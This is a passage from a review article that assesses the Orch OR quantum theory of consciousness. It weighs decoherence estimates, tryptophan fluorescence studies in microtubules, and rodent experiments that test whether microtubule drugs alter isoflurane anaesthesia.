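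Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Orch OR contains no such pulse. They argued that the superposed parts of a tubulin are only femtometres apart, that they carry a dipole and not a net charge, and that the protein and water around them weaken electric forces more than Tegmark had assumed. With these changes, Tegmark's method gave coherence times of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also distrusted the method because it implies that warmer systems stay coherent for longer. Supporters still rely on this reply. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes Tegmark's separation as an error.

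The complaint is fair, since a critic should use the theory's own numbers, but the corrected time is still 250 to 2,500 times shorter than 25 milliseconds. Hagan and colleagues suggested that ordered water, a layer of charged particles around the microtubule and a steady supply of metabolic energy could make up the difference, but they had no measurements showing this in neurons. The tiny separation is also a problem for the theory, because a shift of a femtometre makes very little difference to gravity, for much the same reason that it barely affects ions.

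Entanglement makes the problem harder. In an entangled state that combines "vase" and "faces" across 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, the surroundings need to distinguish the two states of only one tubulin to destroy the coherence of the whole. If this would take 10⁻⁴ seconds for each tubulin, and the tubulins lose coherence independently, the whole state loses coherence 2 × 10¹⁰ times sooner, after about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. The theory therefore needs some collective protection as well as good shielding. Hagan and colleagues suggested that the lattice arrangement might correct errors, as engineers hope to do in quantum computers, but nobody has observed this in a microtubule.

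In 2009, Jeffrey Reimers, Laura McKemmish and colleagues challenged another possible source of protection. The physicist Herbert Fröhlich had proposed in 1968 that energy pumped into a set of vibrating molecules could collect in their slowest shared vibration. Reimers and colleagues distinguished three forms of this effect. In the weak form, a modest amount of energy collects, which might speed up some chemical reactions in cells. In the strong form, a very large amount collects. Only the coherent form puts all the energy into one quantum state, as Orch OR seemed to require. They calculated that this form would need enormous energies and be too fragile to exist in living tissue. A companion paper by McKemmish, Reimers and others argued that no reworking of Orch OR using known physics would produce quantum computing in microtubules.

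Hameroff and Penrose's later answer relied on measurements by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which reported that microtubules resonate at frequencies from thousands to trillions of cycles per second. Their 2014 review used these frequencies to set much shorter collapse times. But resonance alone doesn't show superposition, since ordinary objects such as wine glasses also resonate. According to Khan and colleagues, the group's recordings from cultured neurons showed that oscillations in the microtubules matched the firing of the same neuron and its neighbours better than the membrane voltage did. This would support the claim that microtubules influence firing, which Orch OR needs whether or not the oscillations are quantum. *Quantum theories of consciousness* accepts the recordings as important but says that others still need to establish how stable and reproducible the effects are, and whether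 they meet the quantum conditions that Orch OR requires.

### Ultraviolet light in purified microtubules

Since 2022 the discussion has shifted to tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it as fluorescence. The tubulin protein contains eight tryptophans, so a microtubule holds a dense, regular array of them.

In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), Kalra, Benny and colleagues, including Hameroff and Penrose, measured how far energy travels through this array. They labelled some of the tubulins with a dye that can take energy from an excited tryptophan, then assembled the tubulins into microtubules. The more dye they used, the sooner the tryptophan glow faded, and from the size of this change they calculated how far energy travels before a dye molecule captures it.

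The energy travelled 6.6 nanometres in microtubules and about 4 in loose tubulin. A tubulin is eight nanometres long, so the energy could sometimes reach the next tubulin. The standard theory of energy hopping, which involves no superposition, predicted at most 2.3 nanometres. *Quantum theories of consciousness* takes the difference as a sign that the energy moved as a quantum wave. Kalra and colleagues offered a less exotic possible explanation. Their calculation treated the light-absorbing rings as far apart, but some are so close that their electron clouds may overlap, which would strengthen the hopping.

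They then added one of two anaesthetics, etomidate or isoflurane, and the distance fell by 12 to 15 per cent, to 5.6 or 5.8 nanometres. This shows that these anaesthetics alter the movement of energy in microtubules. A computer model suggested that both drugs bind weakly at 16 places on tubulin without preferring any of them, so they may just alter the electrical conditions around the tryptophans. The team doubted that living things use the energy transfer.

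Orch OR needs a closer match between this damping and unconsciousness. The potency of an anaesthetic generally rises with its solubility in fat, a pattern known as the Meyer–Overton correlation. If damping in microtubules causes unconsciousness, it should follow the same pattern and increase with dose. Travis Craddock and colleagues modelled eight anaesthetics and found such a relationship between potency and vibrations in tubulin. *Quantum theories of consciousness* points out that no experiment has yet shown this relationship.

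Nathan Babcock and colleagues studied a different effect, superradiance, in which many molecules share one excitation and emit light in step, faster than one molecule would alone. In *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), they reported that networks of tryptophans can be superradiant at room temperature, and that the effect grew stronger as tubulins joined into larger structures. This is good evidence that an excitation can spread over many tryptophans as a shared quantum state, but poor evidence that the state is long-lived, because superradiance makes it decay sooner.

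Gassab and Craddock (2026) partially checked Babcock's result in *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy*. They measured the fraction of absorbed light that pig tubulin re-emitted as fluorescence before and after it assembled into microtubules. With light at 280 nanometres, assembly increased this fraction by between 6 and 47 per cent. The range is wide because microtubules scatter light, making it hard to tell how much they absorbed. The increase is in the same direction as Babcock's result.

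At 295 nanometres, which excites tryptophan more selectively, the estimated change lay anywhere between a 59 per cent fall and a 13 per cent rise, so the wavelength that should test the tryptophan network most cleanly gave no clear result. In their simulations, Gassab and Craddock replaced the regular lattice with tubulins in the slightly different shapes that a warm protein takes. The strongest superradiance dropped substantially, and the predicted gain from assembly was only about 5 per cent. They also noted that ordinary changes in a tryptophan's immediate surroundings can alter its fluorescence without any cooperative effect between molecules.

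Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026), in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, modelled how a single excitation changes over time, beginning with the eight tryptophans of one tubulin. When the excitation started in the superradiant state, most of the coherence between the tryptophans was gone after about a nanosecond. When it started in a dark state, in which the waves from different tryptophans cancel and little light escapes, coherence and entanglement lasted throughout the 80-nanosecond simulation. An excitation that started on a single tryptophan faded quickly or slowly depending on which tryptophan it was. One that started as a random mixture with no coherence never developed any.

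They also calculated how long dark states could last in larger structures, up to 1,300 tubulins. In a perfect lattice the lifetime reached milliseconds, the figure closest to what Orch OR originally required. But the model includes only losses through emitted light. It omits the surrounding water and the other ways in which an excited tryptophan loses energy. In Gassab and Craddock's simulations, only about 14 per cent of the excitations in a microtubule end in emitted light. A dark state suppresses this emission but does not prevent the other losses, so in a real microtubule it would probably end within nanoseconds.

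The table compares these times with the 25 milliseconds in the original theory and the 10⁻⁷ seconds in the newer version with beats.

| Time | How long | Too short for 25 milliseconds by | Too short for 10⁻⁷ seconds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, Tegmark's estimate | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 250 billion times | 1 million times |
| Superposition, Hagan's recalculation | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds | 250 to 2,500 times | long enough |
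| Energy movement measured between tryptophans | about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ seconds | 7 million times | about 30 times |
| Dark state in one tubulin, light losses only | at least 8 × 10⁻⁸ seconds | at most 300,000 times | little or nothing |
| Dark state in a perfect lattice, light losses only | about 10⁻³ seconds | about 25 times | long enough |

The measured time in the third row comes from the rate at which energy spread in Kalra's experiment, but energy can hop from place to place without any superposition. The optical states also involve much less matter than the theory requires. One excitation is shared among 1,300 tubulins, whereas the theory requires a superposition of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins whose nuclei differ in position. Nobody has measured a gravitational effect on any of these optical states.

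It is also unclear what would create ultraviolet excitations in the brain. Gassab and colleagues mention reactions with reactive forms of oxygen as one possible source, but they do not claim that neurons process information in this way.

### Rats, mice and microtubule drugs

If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might protect an animal from them. Khan and colleagues tested this in eight male rats with epothilone B, a drug from cancer research that reaches the brain. They put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose the ability to get to its feet when turned on its back. Researchers use loss of this righting reflex as a stand-in for loss of consciousness. The team tested each rat several times before giving it the drug and several times afterwards.

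After the drug, the eight rats took 69 seconds longer on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of them were slower. The people timing the rats did not know which injection each had received. This is a large effect for such a small study.

A serious weakness of the design, which Khan and colleagues discuss, is that the sessions with the drug always came after the sessions without it, and rats can become used to isoflurane. Their most cautious estimate was that repeated exposure could explain about 40 of the 69 seconds of delay. They did not think this was enough to account for the result, and some of their data suggested that closely spaced sessions make rats more sensitive. But when they left out eight unusual measurements, the confidence interval for the delay shrank to between 13 and 43 seconds, a range that includes 40. In four other rats that never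 received the drug, the time to lose the reflex also rose by 69 seconds between the first and last sessions, though over a longer period of about 70 days. A group of untreated rats tested on the same schedule would have separated the drug's effect from that of repeated exposure.

Li, You and Martyn (2025) did use such controls in mice. They randomly assigned the animals to different drugs or salt water, with 11 or 12 in each group, and treated them for two to five weeks. They then raised the isoflurane concentration in steps and found the level at which half the mice lost the righting reflex.

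| Treatment | Effect on microtubules | Isoflurane level, treated mice | Isoflurane level, salt-water controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | stabilises | 0.75 per cent | 0.97 per cent |
| Paclitaxel | stabilises | 1.05 per cent | 0.98 per cent |
| Vinblastine | breaks down | 0.74 per cent | 0.98 per cent |

Epothilone D is a close relative of the drug Khan's group used, but it had the opposite effect, making the mice more sensitive to isoflurane. Vinblastine also made mice more sensitive, although it destabilises microtubules and epothilone D stabilises them. Paclitaxel made mice slightly less sensitive, as Orch OR would predict. The mice on epothilone D also had more carbon dioxide in their blood, so the drug may have affected their breathing. The two studies differed in species, dose and length of treatment, so the mouse results fail to replicate the finding in rats but do not refute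 it.

Supporters have described the mouse study more favourably. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that carried out the rat experiment, says that it "dramatically confirmed" a functional interaction between microtubule drugs and isoflurane. All three drugs did alter the dose the mice needed, but the paper omits that one of the two stabilisers altered it in the wrong direction.

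Evidence from other species is also mixed. Khan and colleagues cite experiments in which drugs that stabilise microtubules affected the anaesthesia of tadpoles, though with different anaesthetics. They also cite a study of patients given microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy before breast cancer surgery. These patients needed more opioid painkiller than other patients, and their blood pressure rose more when the surgeon made the first cut, but their heart rates and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ. They also had various illnesses and had taken various drugs, so it is hard to know what caused the differences.

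Another set of experiments in mice compared isotopes of xenon, a gas that works as an anaesthetic. The isotopes are chemically almost identical, but those whose nuclei have spin turned out to be weaker anaesthetics than those without it. Ordinary chemistry does not obviously explain this difference, and it fits Hameroff and Penrose's later preference for spin. But the result does not show where in the neuron the spin matters. Other researchers have suggested that it affects pairs of electrons in a receptor on the cell's surface, which would not involve microtubules.

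Isoflurane certainly acts on other proteins. It strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical messenger, and it activates neurons that promote sleep. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* identifies another target, a channel that releases calcium stored inside cells. The researchers changed a single amino acid in the channel so that isoflurane no longer activated it, and the altered mice resisted the anaesthetic. This intervention is more precise than giving an animal a cancer drug that acts on microtubules throughout its body. Several proteins could contribute to anaesthesia, so the result does not rule out microtubules, but it weakens the case that anaesthetics work mainly through them.

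Even if microtubules do contribute, the reason might be ordinary. As with colchicine, a drug that disrupts transport inside neurons could change how easily an anaesthetic causes unconsciousness. Khan and colleagues accept that their result is compatible with such explanations. They argue that it is a stricter test of Orch OR, because finding that microtubules made no difference would have counted against that theory, while most other theories make no prediction about them. They also note that other researchers have traced isoflurane's effects on synapses to proteins other than tubulin. Those findings are a reason to look for a different role for microtubules in anaesthesia, though not specifically a quantum one.

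Khan and colleagues suggest using light to measure the brains of living animals, first awake and then anaesthetised, to see whether signals from vibrating microtubules shift or weaken as the animals lose consciousness. This would extend the evidence beyond purified protein, and comparing several anaesthetics could show whether the change follows their potency. But classical vibrations can weaken too, so the researchers would also need a measurement that distinguishes a superposition from an ordinary vibration. To connect the results with Penrose's formula, they would have to show that the superposition lasts until gravity should end it, rather than ending earlier through decoherence.
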